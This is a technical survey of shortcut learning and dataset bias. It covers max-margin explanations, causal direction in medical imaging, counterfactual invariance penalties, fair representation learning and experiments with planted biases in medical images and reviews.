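If the cues are equally predictive but differ in size, the bias is always towards the larger one. If the first cue is twice as large but its μ is less than half the other's, the bias is towards the other cue. The result relies on an approximation of an extremely wide network, and the difference between the cues first appears in a ninth derivative. It gives the direction of the bias but little information about its strength, so the experiments are better evidence.

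The two influences are also hard to separate in a trained model. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label. On Waterbirds, where landbirds are the large majority, this class imbalance acted as a second shortcut. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the model learns later than another.

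### When the intended cue is perfect

In the calculation by Alavi, a model used the background because the bird's appearance was sometimes misleading. That explanation fails if the bird's appearance always indicates the right label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore studied tasks that should be easy: the intended cue determines the label, a flat boundary can separate the classes, and the misleading cue has only two values. In one experiment, a classifier had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an added number representing a background colour. The researchers reversed the link between colour and label for the test. The stronger the link had been in training, the less accurate the classifier was.

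This is surprising, because the simplest version of such a task causes no trouble. Let the bird cue equal the label y, which is 1 or −1, and let the background cue be B or −B, agreeing with the label in a share p of the images. If ordinary training continues long enough on separable data, a linear model approaches the *max-margin* solution. An example's margin is its label times the model's score, and this solution has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. With one weight for the bird and one for the background, the typical images and the exceptions require

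$$w_{\text{bird}} + B\,w_{\text{back}} \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{bird}} - B\,w_{\text{back}} \ge 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for the bird and 0 for the background. A single exception is enough to produce this result, however close p is to 100%.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the failure on richer data to two kinds of skew. The *geometric skew* arises because real birds differ from one another, and classifying many varied birds by appearance takes larger weights than classifying a few. A model can keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and appearance mainly for the exceptions. The *statistical skew* arises because training stops before it reaches the max-margin solution. From a start at zero, the first step changes the two weights in the ratio

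$$1 : B(2p-1)$$

With B = 2 and p = 0.95, the background's weight is 1.8 times the bird's after this step, and the model gets every misleading image wrong. Further training corrects this, but the background can keep some weight for a long time.

The two skews call for different responses. Giving the exceptions the same total weight as the typical images effectively sets p to one half, which makes the background's share of the first step zero. This reweighting does not change the max-margin solution, which depends on which distinct examples are present, not on their weights. A developer therefore needs more distinct exceptions to counter the geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear models don't rely on the misleading cue in these easy tasks when both skews are absent.

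Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to the preference for max-margin solutions itself. Each of their artificial examples consisted of 300 numbers. One always equalled the label, another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. Logistic regression classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On new data, it was right for about 90% of the examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

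They again explain this by the size of the weights. The intended cue needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, while the shortcut needs only 0.1. The shortcut gives the exceptions a margin of −1, but the model can memorize them by their noise. Weights built from the exceptions' noise raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of noise values, d, and disturb the other margins only in proportion to √d. If there are few exceptions and enough noise values, and the shortcut is large enough, relying on the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions takes smaller weights than any classifier that relies more on the intended cue.

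Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are nearly unbiased, which seems to conflict with this result. Their artificial inputs contained only the two cues, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorize exceptions. Whether a linear model relies on the shortcut therefore depends on what else the input contains.

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose a loss that falls as the margin grows and rises again beyond a threshold. This pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their artificial task, with more examples than inputs, a linear classifier must use the intended cue alone to achieve equal margins. They report that the method needed no record of the shortcut in the training data and, on several vision and language tasks, did at least as well as two-stage methods that require more computation.

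The argument holds only if the intended cue always determines the label. Otherwise, ignoring the background can lower average accuracy on similar data whichever loss function is used, as in Alavi's calculation. If X-rays are ambiguous or labels are inconsistent, a loss that favours equal margins could also make a model fit the labellers' mistakes. Before choosing such a loss, a developer should check whether people can reliably label the inputs without the shortcut cue.

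### Six cases in five schemes

The table shows how the 2011 types and the four later schemes classify the same cases. The group column uses the 2024 definition by Ye and colleagues.

| Case | 2011 type | Learned rule | Stage of harm | Origin | Group definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind cows | Selection, if the collector favoured pastures | Shortcut, if a model relies on it | Representation | World-induced, perhaps strengthened by sampling | Spurious, if grass also appears without cows |
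| Objects always in the centre | Capture | Shortcut, if a model examines only the centre | Representation, or evaluation if the benchmark is the same | None | Unclear |
| Hospital mark on X-rays | Capture and selection | Shortcut, if a model relies on it | Measurement and representation | Both | Spurious, if the mark appears on ill and healthy patients |
| "Not" in contradictions | None, with label bias the closest | Shortcut, if a model relies on the word alone | Measurement, loosely | Sampling-induced, accidental | Spurious, if "not" occurs with other labels too |
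| No images of empty grass | Negative set | None until a model exploits the gap | Representation | Sampling-induced, accidental | Excluded, since grass occurs only with cows |
| Duplicate in the test set | None | None, but it can hide an overfitting rule | Evaluation, loosely | None | None |

The table has no columns for predictivity, availability or the two skews because they can vary within a row. For example, grass that fills most of a photograph is highly available, but cropping tightly around the cow makes it less available without weakening the link between cows and grass.

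Centred objects are the hardest case to classify. If objects of every class sit in the middle, position is not correlated with the label, so the division by origin doesn't apply. Yet a model that examines only the centre would do well on such pictures and fail on others, so its rule is a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. If a shortcut has to rely on a spurious correlation, the same case is dataset bias without a shortcut. The group definition is ambiguous here, since a central position is non-predictive and occurs with every label but is correlated with none. Balancing groups can't help when every object is in the same place, but shifting the images, as Torralba and Efros advised, can.

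The hospital mark fits two categories in three of the schemes because it involves two facts. A device or technician put the mark on the image, and the dataset combines images from hospitals whose pneumonia rates differ, partly for real reasons. Removing the mark and balancing the hospitals are both reasonable responses, but each addresses only one of these facts.

The oldest scheme has the most useful label for the missing pictures of empty grass, "negative set bias", because from it the developer knows to look for pictures without cows. "Representation bias" and "sampling-induced" are also correct, but they don't identify which pictures are missing.

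Negation words fit none of the schemes that sort by cause. Suresh and Guttag count annotators' cognitive biases as measurement bias, but they mean errors in the labels, and the labels here may all be correct. Calling the correlation sampling-induced implies that the sentence pairs are a distorted sample of some existing population, but workers wrote the hypotheses for the dataset. More careful sampling would therefore not address the cause, which is the writing task.

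The duplicate comes closest to evaluation bias, although that type is about benchmarks that don't represent the people a model will serve. A duplicate may represent those people well and still let an overfitting rule pass.

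## Why can the causal history of a correlation change the remedy?

Most of the schemes so far do not distinguish cases where the input causes the label from cases where the label causes the input. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) argue that developers need to know the direction of causation before they choose a remedy for a mismatch between their training data and the patients their model will be used on.

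In a *causal-direction* task, the input causes the label, while in an *anti-causal* task, the label, or the condition it records, causes the input. To tell which applies, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone edits the image before the label exists. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label. A biopsy result depends on tissue, so retouching a photograph of the skin wouldn't change it. Predicting the result from the photograph is therefore an anti-causal task. But if a dermatologist looks at the photograph and writes "suspicious", retouching could change that word, so predicting the word from the same photograph is a causal-direction task.

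This test doesn't always give a clear answer. A radiologist's report depends on the scan, but the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests. If an experienced doctor's readings almost always agree with biopsies, a developer could reasonably treat the readings as records of the disease itself. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state their assumptions.

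### Five kinds of mismatch

Castro and colleagues distinguish five ways in which training data can differ from the data a model meets in use.

| Type | Direction of the task | What differs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Causal | The people, for example in age or diet | Often none, if the training data cover the new population |
| Annotation shift | Causal | The label that the same image would get | Calibrate the labels or annotate again |
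| Prevalence shift | Anti-causal | How common the condition is | Reweight the classes |
| Manifestation shift | Anti-causal | How the condition shows itself in the body | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition shift | Either | How the device records the body | Align and normalize the images, or harmonize them |

For prevalence shift, each training example with label y gets the weight

$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

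Reweighting works when only the mix of ill and healthy patients differs between the two datasets, because patients within each group look the same in both. Under annotation shift, the new hospital would label the same scan differently, and reweighting cannot change labels.

Two shifts can combine to create a cue. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer dataset collected with a high-resolution research scanner from mostly younger patients, and a model that will later be used on images from ordinary clinical scanners. Age and image quality would be correlated, so the model could learn to predict cancer risk from image quality.

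Causal direction also affects whether unlabelled images are useful. In an anti-causal task, images may form clusters that correspond to the condition, and unlabelled images can help locate those clusters. In a causal-direction task, such as outlining a tumour the way a doctor would, images without outlines don't show how doctors draw them. Castro and colleagues therefore expect little fundamental benefit from unlabelled images in such tasks, but they knew of no systematic test of this in medical imaging.

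### What an invariant model must satisfy

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use causal diagrams to work out how to train a model to ignore a named cue. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the cue, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the cue had had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to the cue if, apart from cases with probability zero,

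$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For example, a model that predicts whether readers will find a review helpful should give the same answer if "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".

Nobody can check directly from ordinary data whether a model is invariant, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical conditions that an invariant model must satisfy. An invariant model can use only the part of the input that the cue doesn't affect, such as how clearly somebody writes. The causal diagram determines how this part relates to the cue, and their theorem covers three cases.

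Predicting helpfulness is a causal-direction task, since readers vote after reading the text. Suppose the kind of product is a common cause of sentiment and votes, because people who buy books write happier reviews and also vote more generously:

clarity → votes ← product → sentiment

Two arrows meet at the votes, which blocks the path, so clarity and sentiment are independent. An invariant model's predictions must then be independent of the cue:

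$$f(X) \perp Z$$

Predicting a star rating from the text of a film review is an anti-causal task, since the writer's opinion produces the text. Let the cue be the film's genre, and suppose that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films:

praise ← rating ← audience → genre

No arrows meet on this path, so praise and genre are correlated. Among reviews with the same rating, however, they are independent. An invariant model's predictions must therefore be independent of the cue given the label:

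$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

The same condition applies in an anti-causal task if selection links the rating and the genre.

The remaining case is a causal-direction task in which selection, and no common cause, links cue and label. Selecting reviews by sentiment and votes also links sentiment to whatever influences votes, including clarity. Comparing only reviews with the same votes removes that link, so the predictions must again be independent of the cue given the label. But here the theorem needs an extra condition, which is that the association is *purely spurious*:

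$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

where X_Z^⊥ is the part of the input that the cue doesn't affect. Once somebody knows this part and the cue, the rest of the text must give no further information about the label. The condition would fail if happy buyers wrote longer reviews and the extra detail made these more helpful.

To train a model towards the right condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss. With two values each for the cue and the label, the unconditional penalty is

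$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

and the conditional penalty is

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The unconditional MMD penalty pushes a model towards the same mix of predictions for both values of the cue. The conditional penalty does the same within each label. Fairness researchers call these two requirements demographic parity and equalized odds, and a model usually can't satisfy both.

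Invariance is useful when the link between cue and label changes. Veitch and colleagues prove that if everything else stays the same, including the overall share of each label, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model for the new data. This holds in anti-causal tasks, where the label causes the input. In causal-direction tasks, where the input causes the label, the result also requires the association between cue and label to be purely spurious. If a common cause produces that association, its effect on the label must add to the input's effect without interacting with it.

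A model that isn't invariant may still do better than one that is. Suppose one type of scanner shows a bright spot in every ill patient and never in a healthy one, while another type never shows the spot. The spot then always indicates illness, but an invariant model has to ignore it because whether it appears depends on the scanner. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that invariance can discard evidence that is useful everywhere.

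### Testing the penalties on text

Veitch and colleagues tested their theory by fine-tuning BERT with each penalty at various strengths. In one experiment, they planted a cue in Amazon reviews by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". The label was whether the review's star rating was high, which makes the task anti-causal. In the training data, the suffix matched the label in 30% of reviews, so a model could use it in reverse. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the prediction changed. At best, 1.4% of predictions changed with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the unconditional penalty, which also lowered accuracy considerably at high strengths.

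Another experiment used sentiment as the cue and the star rating as a proxy for it. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and the causal-direction task was to predict whether readers found the review helpful. The researchers tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the anti-causal task, the unconditional penalty made them more sensitive.

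They also varied the link between sentiment and label in the test data. Sentiment matched the label in 30% of training reviews. When it matched in 80% of test reviews, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did better on such data but somewhat worse on data like the training data.

The helpfulness data don't quite reproduce the common cause in the diagram. The researchers created the link by making the number of votes that counted as "helpful" depend on the review's sentiment, which is more like two hospitals using different rules to label scans. The unconditional penalty is the right remedy for both situations under the theory, so the result supports the theory, but the experiment doesn't test a common cause such as the kind of product.

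The researchers also tested a cue they hadn't planted, negation words in MultiNLI. The dataset's writers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy and only slightly lowered average accuracy, whereas the unconditional penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same answer and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

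### Independence without invariance

A model can satisfy the right independence condition without being invariant, because the condition compares groups of inputs, while invariance concerns each input. Veitch and colleagues call this gap a fundamental limit of data in which each input exists in only one version. The condition can also hold by accident if the training data lack some values of the cue, or if the diagram omits a common cause of the cue and the input.

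Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing a cue would change a model's prediction. For example, suppose a model predicts "helpful" for happy shoe reviews and unhappy hat reviews, and "unhelpful" for the other two kinds. If all four kinds are equally common, it predicts "helpful" for half of the happy reviews and half of the unhappy ones, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. Yet changing any review's sentiment would reverse the prediction. Swapping the suffixes and adjectives therefore gives better evidence of invariance than a low penalty does.

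They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that the cue doesn't affect. If the cue affects every input, as when a device alters the whole image, the predictor has to give everyone the same answer.

The earlier example of two scanners, where the second doubles all brightness values, shows why. A healthy patient measures 2 on the first scanner and 4 on the second, and an ill patient measures 4 and 8. An invariant model that sees only brightness must treat all three values alike, so it can't separate ill patients from healthy ones. If the image also contains the scanner's name, the model can use it to halve the values from the second scanner, and so become invariant to the scanner while still separating the two groups. This is an exception to the result of Fawkes and Evans, and it depends on the second scanner doubling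 the values exactly.

### Fair and unfair differences

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, consider medical images from different groups of patients. A group can be defined by age or sex, for example, or by the hospital that took the scan. They divide the image into features x_d that the disease causes and features x_g that reveal the group. A dataset meets their *no-bias criterion* if

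$$P(y \mid x_d, x_g) = P(y \mid x_d)$$

within the data as collected. Once a model has the signs of disease, knowing the group then doesn't improve its predictions, so even an error-free learner would have no reason to use the group.

A dataset can violate this criterion because the groups differ in how common the disease is (prevalence disparity), how it looks (presentation disparity) or how people label it (annotation disparity). Jones and colleagues classify each difference as fair or unfair. As a rough guide, they suggest asking whether the difference would remain in an unbiased setting where doctors will use the model. If not, it is probably unfair. They add that medical ethicists may need to help decide.

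Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, which is a fair prevalence disparity. Ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) is appropriate here, and a developer may give the model the patient's age, since hiding it would make the predictions worse. An unfair disparity arises in a set of skin biopsies when unequal access to dermatologists has distorted the share of positive results in different racial groups. Jones and colleagues consider several remedies sound for this, including collecting more data, resampling the groups, and training the model on representations that don't reveal the group.

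Breast cancer looks different in men and women, partly because of breast density. This is a fair presentation disparity, and ERM is again appropriate, but the model may be less accurate for one group because the disease is harder to see in that group. In the unfair example, some regions send patients for an ultrasound later than others do, so the disease looks more advanced in their images. Jones and colleagues don't know whether any current training method can correct this, and they recommend collecting better data.

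Annotation disparities can be fair too. Doctors may give patients with the same bone scan different diagnoses because age affects which disease is more likely. A model trained with empirical risk minimization will reproduce this practice, which is fine if the hospitals that use the model follow it as well. A disparity is unfair if, for example, a language model extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. Correcting such errors during training requires strong assumptions about how they arise, so it may be necessary to relabel the data by a consistent rule. The test labels have the same errors, so it is also hard to measure whether a remedy has worked.

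### Two hospitals with the same label counts

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, with 600 labelled positive at A and 200 at B. A mark on the scan reveals the hospital. At least three histories could produce these counts:

- *Sicker patients.* The disease is more common among A's patients, and all labels are correct.
- *Over-selection.* The disease affects 20% of patients at both hospitals, but A's archive kept too many of the positive scans. All labels are correct.
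- *Loose labelling.* Each hospital has 200 true cases and 400 borderline scans of healthy patients. A's staff marked the borderline scans positive, and B's marked them negative.

The table shows what happens if a developer reweights A's scans until 20% of them count as positive. It also shows whether a classifier that always recognizes the true condition would meet each penalty's requirement on the original data.

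| History | True cases at A and B | Correct share of A's positive labels after reweighting | Scans the perfect classifier calls positive, A and B | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 600 and 200 | All | 60% and 20% | Broken | Met |
| Over-selection | 600 and 200 | All | 60% and 20% | Broken | Met |
| Loose labelling | 200 and 200 | One third | 20% and 20% | Met | Broken |

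Reweighting is the right remedy for over-selection. Positive scans from A get a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and negative scans get 0.8/0.4, or 2. A's 600 positive scans then count as 200 and its 400 negative scans as 800, just as at B. The hospital no longer predicts the label, and all the labels are still correct.

The same weights can't correct loose labelling. They reduce A's positive labels from 600 to an effective 200, but two thirds of these still belong to healthy patients. Although the totals are now balanced, the mark still helps the model predict the label, because borderline scans are labelled positive at A and negative at B. Somebody has to relabel the 400 scans of healthy patients labelled positive at A.

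If A's patients really are sicker and will remain so, reweighting does harm. Take scans that are too unclear to reveal anything about the disease. A model that takes the hospital into account can call them positive at A and negative at B, which is right for 60% of these patients at A and 80% at B, or 70% on average. After reweighting, it would call them negative at both hospitals and be right for 40% at A and 80% at B, or 60% on average.

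The unconditional penalty also does harm here. The perfect classifier calls 60% of A's scans positive and 20% of B's, so its predictions depend on the hospital. Equalizing these shares would require at least 400 errors among the 2,000 scans, limiting accuracy to 80%. The perfect classifier satisfies the conditional requirement because it calls every ill patient positive and every healthy patient negative at both hospitals.

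Jones and colleagues' advice to hide the group in cases of unfair prevalence disparity needs some caution. In the over-selected archive, 75% of the positive scans come from hospital A, but only 33% of the negative ones do. A representation that contains the diagnosis therefore also contains information about the hospital, and removing all of that information would make the diagnosis less accurate. A developer can avoid this by reweighting first or by hiding the hospital only among scans with the same label.

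Loose labelling reverses which penalty is compatible with a perfect classifier. The perfect classifier marks 20% of scans as positive at both hospitals, as the unconditional penalty requires. But among scans labelled positive, it marks only a third as positive at A and all of them at B, so the conditional penalty would push it away from correct predictions.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove a general version of this contrast. If label errors link group and label, invariance corresponds to the prediction being independent of the group. If selection on the label links them, it corresponds to that independence holding given the label. If people enter the dataset because of their group and their other inputs, invariance corresponds to calibration, meaning that the label is independent of the group given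 the prediction.

They also simulated these biases in a dataset of people's incomes and tested the models on unbiased data. With selection on the label, an ordinary model that used the group scored 85.7%, while an invariant model scored 86.6%, the same as a model trained on unbiased data. With label errors, the ordinary model scored 80.3%, the invariant model 82.0% and the model trained on unbiased data 86.7%, so invariance recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The reason is the same as in the hospital example, where a model that ignores the hospital is trained on 400 borderline scans labelled positive and 400 labelled negative, and can't determine which staff were right.

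### If the diagram is wrong

The recommendations for the two hospitals depend on facts the data don't contain. The sicker-patients and over-selection histories can produce the same scans and labels. They differ only in how common the disease will be among A's future patients, which no analysis of the 2,000 scans can reveal. Jones and colleagues conclude that every remedy relies on causal assumptions, whether or not a developer states them.

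A different history could also produce the same scans and labels as loose labelling. Perhaps A refers patients earlier than B, and A's 400 borderline scans show early disease, while B's come from healthy people. A's labels would then be correct, and experts who relabelled the borderline scans by appearance alone would turn 400 correct labels into errors. They would need biopsies or later records to find out which history is true.

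Sometimes only part of a difference may persist. If the disease affects 40% of A's patients and selective archiving raised the share in the dataset to 60%, the correct weights are 0.4/0.6 for positive scans and 0.6/0.4 for negative ones. Reweighting to 20% would remove a real difference along with the one that archiving created.

Even the conditional penalty can go wrong when A's patients are sicker. The perfect classifier met the penalty's condition by giving only certain answers, but real models give probabilities. If A's ill patients also have more advanced disease, a good model will be more confident about them than about B's ill patients. The penalty treats this difference in confidence as dependence on the hospital and pushes the model to ignore real evidence. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the part of the input unaffected by the cue has no links to the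 cue except those in the diagram, and that it discards too much information when this assumption fails.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try both penalties on reward models, which learn from preference data and then help train a language model. In their causal diagram, a cue such as an answer's length directly affects which answer a rater prefers. This resembles loose labelling, and they derive the unconditional penalty from the diagram. They also test a conditional version, applied separately to chosen and rejected answers, for the practical reason that developers mainly want the model to produce the kind of answer people choose. The diagram does not support the conditional version if raters chose many answers only for their length.

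An incomplete diagram can also make a remedy fail. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell small digits from large ones in images containing a band of noise whose colour was linked to the label. Balancing colour and label raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. When the images also contained a green cross whose position was linked to the label, balancing only the colour left worst-group accuracy at 55.5%. Adding the conditional penalty for colour reduced it to chance level, probably because the network came to rely on the cross. In another version, the colour depended on both the digit and the cue. Balancing left worst-group accuracy at zero, but adding the same penalty improved it markedly, so the two datasets on which balancing failed needed different next steps.

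Combining remedies can also invalidate the causal diagram that justifies one of them. Suppose there are 100 reviews of each kind, clear or unclear and happy or unhappy, so that clarity and sentiment are unrelated. Readers find 90 of the clear happy reviews helpful, 50 of the clear unhappy ones, 50 of the unclear happy ones and 10 of the unclear unhappy ones. Overall, 70% of happy reviews and 30% of unhappy ones are helpful. If a developer reweights the reviews so that both figures are 50%, clear reviews make up about 40% of the happy reviews and 60% of the unhappy ones. The reweighting removes the link between sentiment and votes but links sentiment to clarity. An unconditional penalty would then push the model to rely less on clarity, which is the evidence it should use.

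Schrouff and colleagues observed this problem in Amazon reviews with a planted cue. When they trained on the original data, a medium or strong unconditional penalty kept accuracy about the same regardless of how the cue was linked to helpfulness in the test data. When they balanced the data first, medium penalties made accuracy less stable, and the models were less accurate overall. For causal-direction tasks like this one, they recommend using the penalty without balancing the data first.

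## Do remedies work differently on different types when tested?

The causal arguments predict that a remedy suited to one type of bias will do less for another type, or even harm. A test of this needs at least two remedies and two types. Let G(m, t) be the accuracy that method m gains over ordinary training (ERM) on data with bias of type t. The *interaction* between methods 1 and 2 and types s and t is

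$$\big[G(1,s)-G(2,s)\big]-\big[G(1,t)-G(2,t)\big]$$

If the interaction between type and remedy is zero, one method outperforms the other by the same margin on both types, so a developer can choose between them without knowing the type. The type affects the choice only if the interaction is large enough to change which method is better. Veitch and colleagues found signs of such an effect in their text experiments, but few other experiments vary both the type and the remedy.

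### A limit on hiding the group

*Fair representation learning* trains a model so that its internal representation of an image contains no information about the patient's group, such as sex or age. It is a form of invariance penalty. In the usual adversarial version, a second network learns to predict the group from the representation, while the main network learns both to recognize the disease and to make the second network fail.

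Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this can't pay off when the test data match the training data. The paper continues the work of *No Fair Lunch* and again divides an image into features X_Z that the disease causes and features X_A that reveal the group A. The proof compares the representation R_fair with the representation R_ERM that ordinary training would produce. Let I be mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. Fair training is *effective* if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept:

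$$I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{ERM}}) > I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{fair}}) = 0$$

It is *harmless* if the representation still contains everything in the test images that helps to predict the label Y:

$$I_{\text{test}}(Y; R_{\text{fair}}) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X_Z, X_A)$$

Ordinary training favors keeping group information only if it improves predictions beyond what the disease features allow, so discarding it can be effective only if the training data are biased. Discarding it is harmless only if it would not have improved predictions on the test data, which requires the test data to be unbiased. Training and test data from the same distribution can't meet both requirements.

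In the earlier example of two hospitals, a model that used the hospital to judge unclear scans was right 70% of the time, and one that ignored the hospital was right 60% of the time. If hospital A's archive kept too many positive scans and only 20% of its future patients are ill, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's rises to 80%.

The proof doesn't show how large the loss will be. It also assumes that ordinary training keeps exactly the information the model needs. A model with little training data may pick up useless group features, and hiding the group might then help even on test data that matches the training data. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. They use the proof to explain why four earlier benchmarking studies with matching test data found no consistent gain over ERM.

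### Three biases planted in medical images

To test the method when the data do change, Jones and colleagues used eleven pairs of a dataset and a group attribute, with datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the back of the eye. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and introduced each of the three disparities from *No Fair Lunch* by altering the data on ill patients in one group. They trained 660 models, using four versions of each pair, three training methods and five runs of each combination, and tested them all on unaltered data.

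| Training data | Change to ill patients in the affected group | Effect of hiding the group, compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | No change or lower accuracy, in both groups |
| Presentation disparity | Blurred half of their images | Higher accuracy for the affected group if the images strongly reveal the group |
| Prevalence disparity | Removed half of them | Little benefit |
| Annotation disparity | Labelled half of them healthy | Little benefit |

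The paper presents the accuracy differences in charts. For the last two rows, the results section reports little benefit, while the discussion reports that the method consistently did worse than ERM.

The exception may arise because blurring leaves a new trace in the images, while removing or mislabelling patients does not. In the training data, only ill patients in the affected group had artificially blurred images, so the blur indicated both the disease and the group. Training a model to hide the group would therefore also reduce its reliance on the blur. The planted biases may also differ in severity, since blurring keeps every patient and every correct label. The experiment compares three particular alterations, and a milder labelling bias or a heavier blur might have given a different ranking.

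The results also don't clearly support the causal theory's predictions about which penalty works better. In the largest experiment on the three disparities, Jones and colleagues tested an unconditional and a conditional version of their method. According to the theory, the unconditional version should have had an advantage with the mislabelled patients and the conditional version with the removed ones, but they report the same trends for both versions. This doesn't refute the theory, because adversarial training enforces independence only approximately, and the researchers used one group of settings for all the datasets.

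How easily a model could recognize the group predicted a remedy's success better than the type of disparity did. Jones and colleagues measured this *subgroup separability* by training classifiers to identify the group. Hiding the group raised accuracy for the affected group without lowering it for the other when separability was high, but substantially lowered accuracy for both when it was low. This trend was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that when separability is low, features of the group and the disease are more entangled, so removing one set damages the other.

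*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) lists the separability scores, which range from an AUC of 0.642 for recognizing sex in eye photographs to 0.986 for recognizing it in one collection of chest X-rays. All six pairs that score above 0.9 use chest X-rays, and all five that score below it use skin or eye images, so the effect of separability is hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between these datasets, such as the diseases and the kind of image.

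### When wrong labels do little damage

Separability also affects whether a bias needs a remedy at all. For an image x, label y and group a, Jones and Glocker write the prediction as an average over the groups:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

If the image reveals the group, p(a | x) is close to 0 or 1 and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, the model has to apply nearly the same blend of the two rules to both groups.

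Suppose 60% of patients with a certain faint shadow are ill in each of two equally large groups. In one group, staff label a quarter of the ill patients healthy, so only 45% of its patients with the shadow are labeled ill, compared with 60% in the other group. A model that recognizes the group will call patients with the shadow in the mislabeled group healthy, although most of them are ill. A model that can't recognize the group learns from the average of 52.5% and calls everyone with the shadow ill, because the correct labels in one group make up for the errors in the other.

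In an experiment with the same rate of mislabelling, Jones and Glocker trained twenty models for each of the eleven pairs, ten on correct labels and ten on data in which a quarter of the affected group's ill patients had the wrong label. On correctly labelled test data, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for pairs with a separability below 0.9. Above that, the losses tended to grow with separability and occurred mainly in the affected group. For sex in the MIMIC X-rays, the other group lost accuracy too, perhaps because learning a separate rule for each group left less data for each rule.

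An annotation disparity of a given size can thus do clear harm in one dataset and little in another. Low separability offers a model some protection, but hiding the group from the model brought little benefit in the experiment with planted disparities. Label errors were twice as common there, which may be part of the reason. In the example with the shadow, labelling half of the affected patients healthy would lower the average share of positive labels to 45%. A model that couldn't recognize the group would then call everyone with the shadow healthy, including the patients in the group with correct labels.

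Jones and colleagues hoped that the type of bias would also explain a conflict in earlier work. Methods that hide a cue worked on simple datasets of coloured digits (Kim and colleagues, 2019; Tartaglione and colleagues, 2021) but failed on CIFAR-S, a more complex image benchmark (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020). Jones and colleagues conjecture that the structure of the data and of the shift determines whether these methods work. Their experiments on medical images give this idea some support, but they did not run experiments on CIFAR-S to find out which of its features caused the failure.

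### Five remedies for planted shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared a wider range of remedies:

- *Deep feature reweighting*, which Roder and Schweighofer tested on Waterbirds, retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images.
- *Group DRO* gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss.
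- *P-ClArC* estimates the direction v in the model's internal representation that corresponds to the cue, then removes differences between images along it.
- *RR-ClArC* estimates the same direction but adds a penalty for sensitivity to it, such as λ(∇f · v)², where ∇f is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the representation.
- *CFKD* uses an image generator to alter each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

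The researchers linked one cue to the label in each of four datasets. In synthetic images of small squares, they linked background brightness to the brightness of the square. In portraits, they linked the opacity of an added watermark to smiling in one dataset, and gender to blond hair in another. In tissue images from Camelyon17, they linked the colour typical of a hospital to cancer.

Each dataset had two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue pointed to the right class in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue was split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. Each training set had 800 images, with eight in each rare group.

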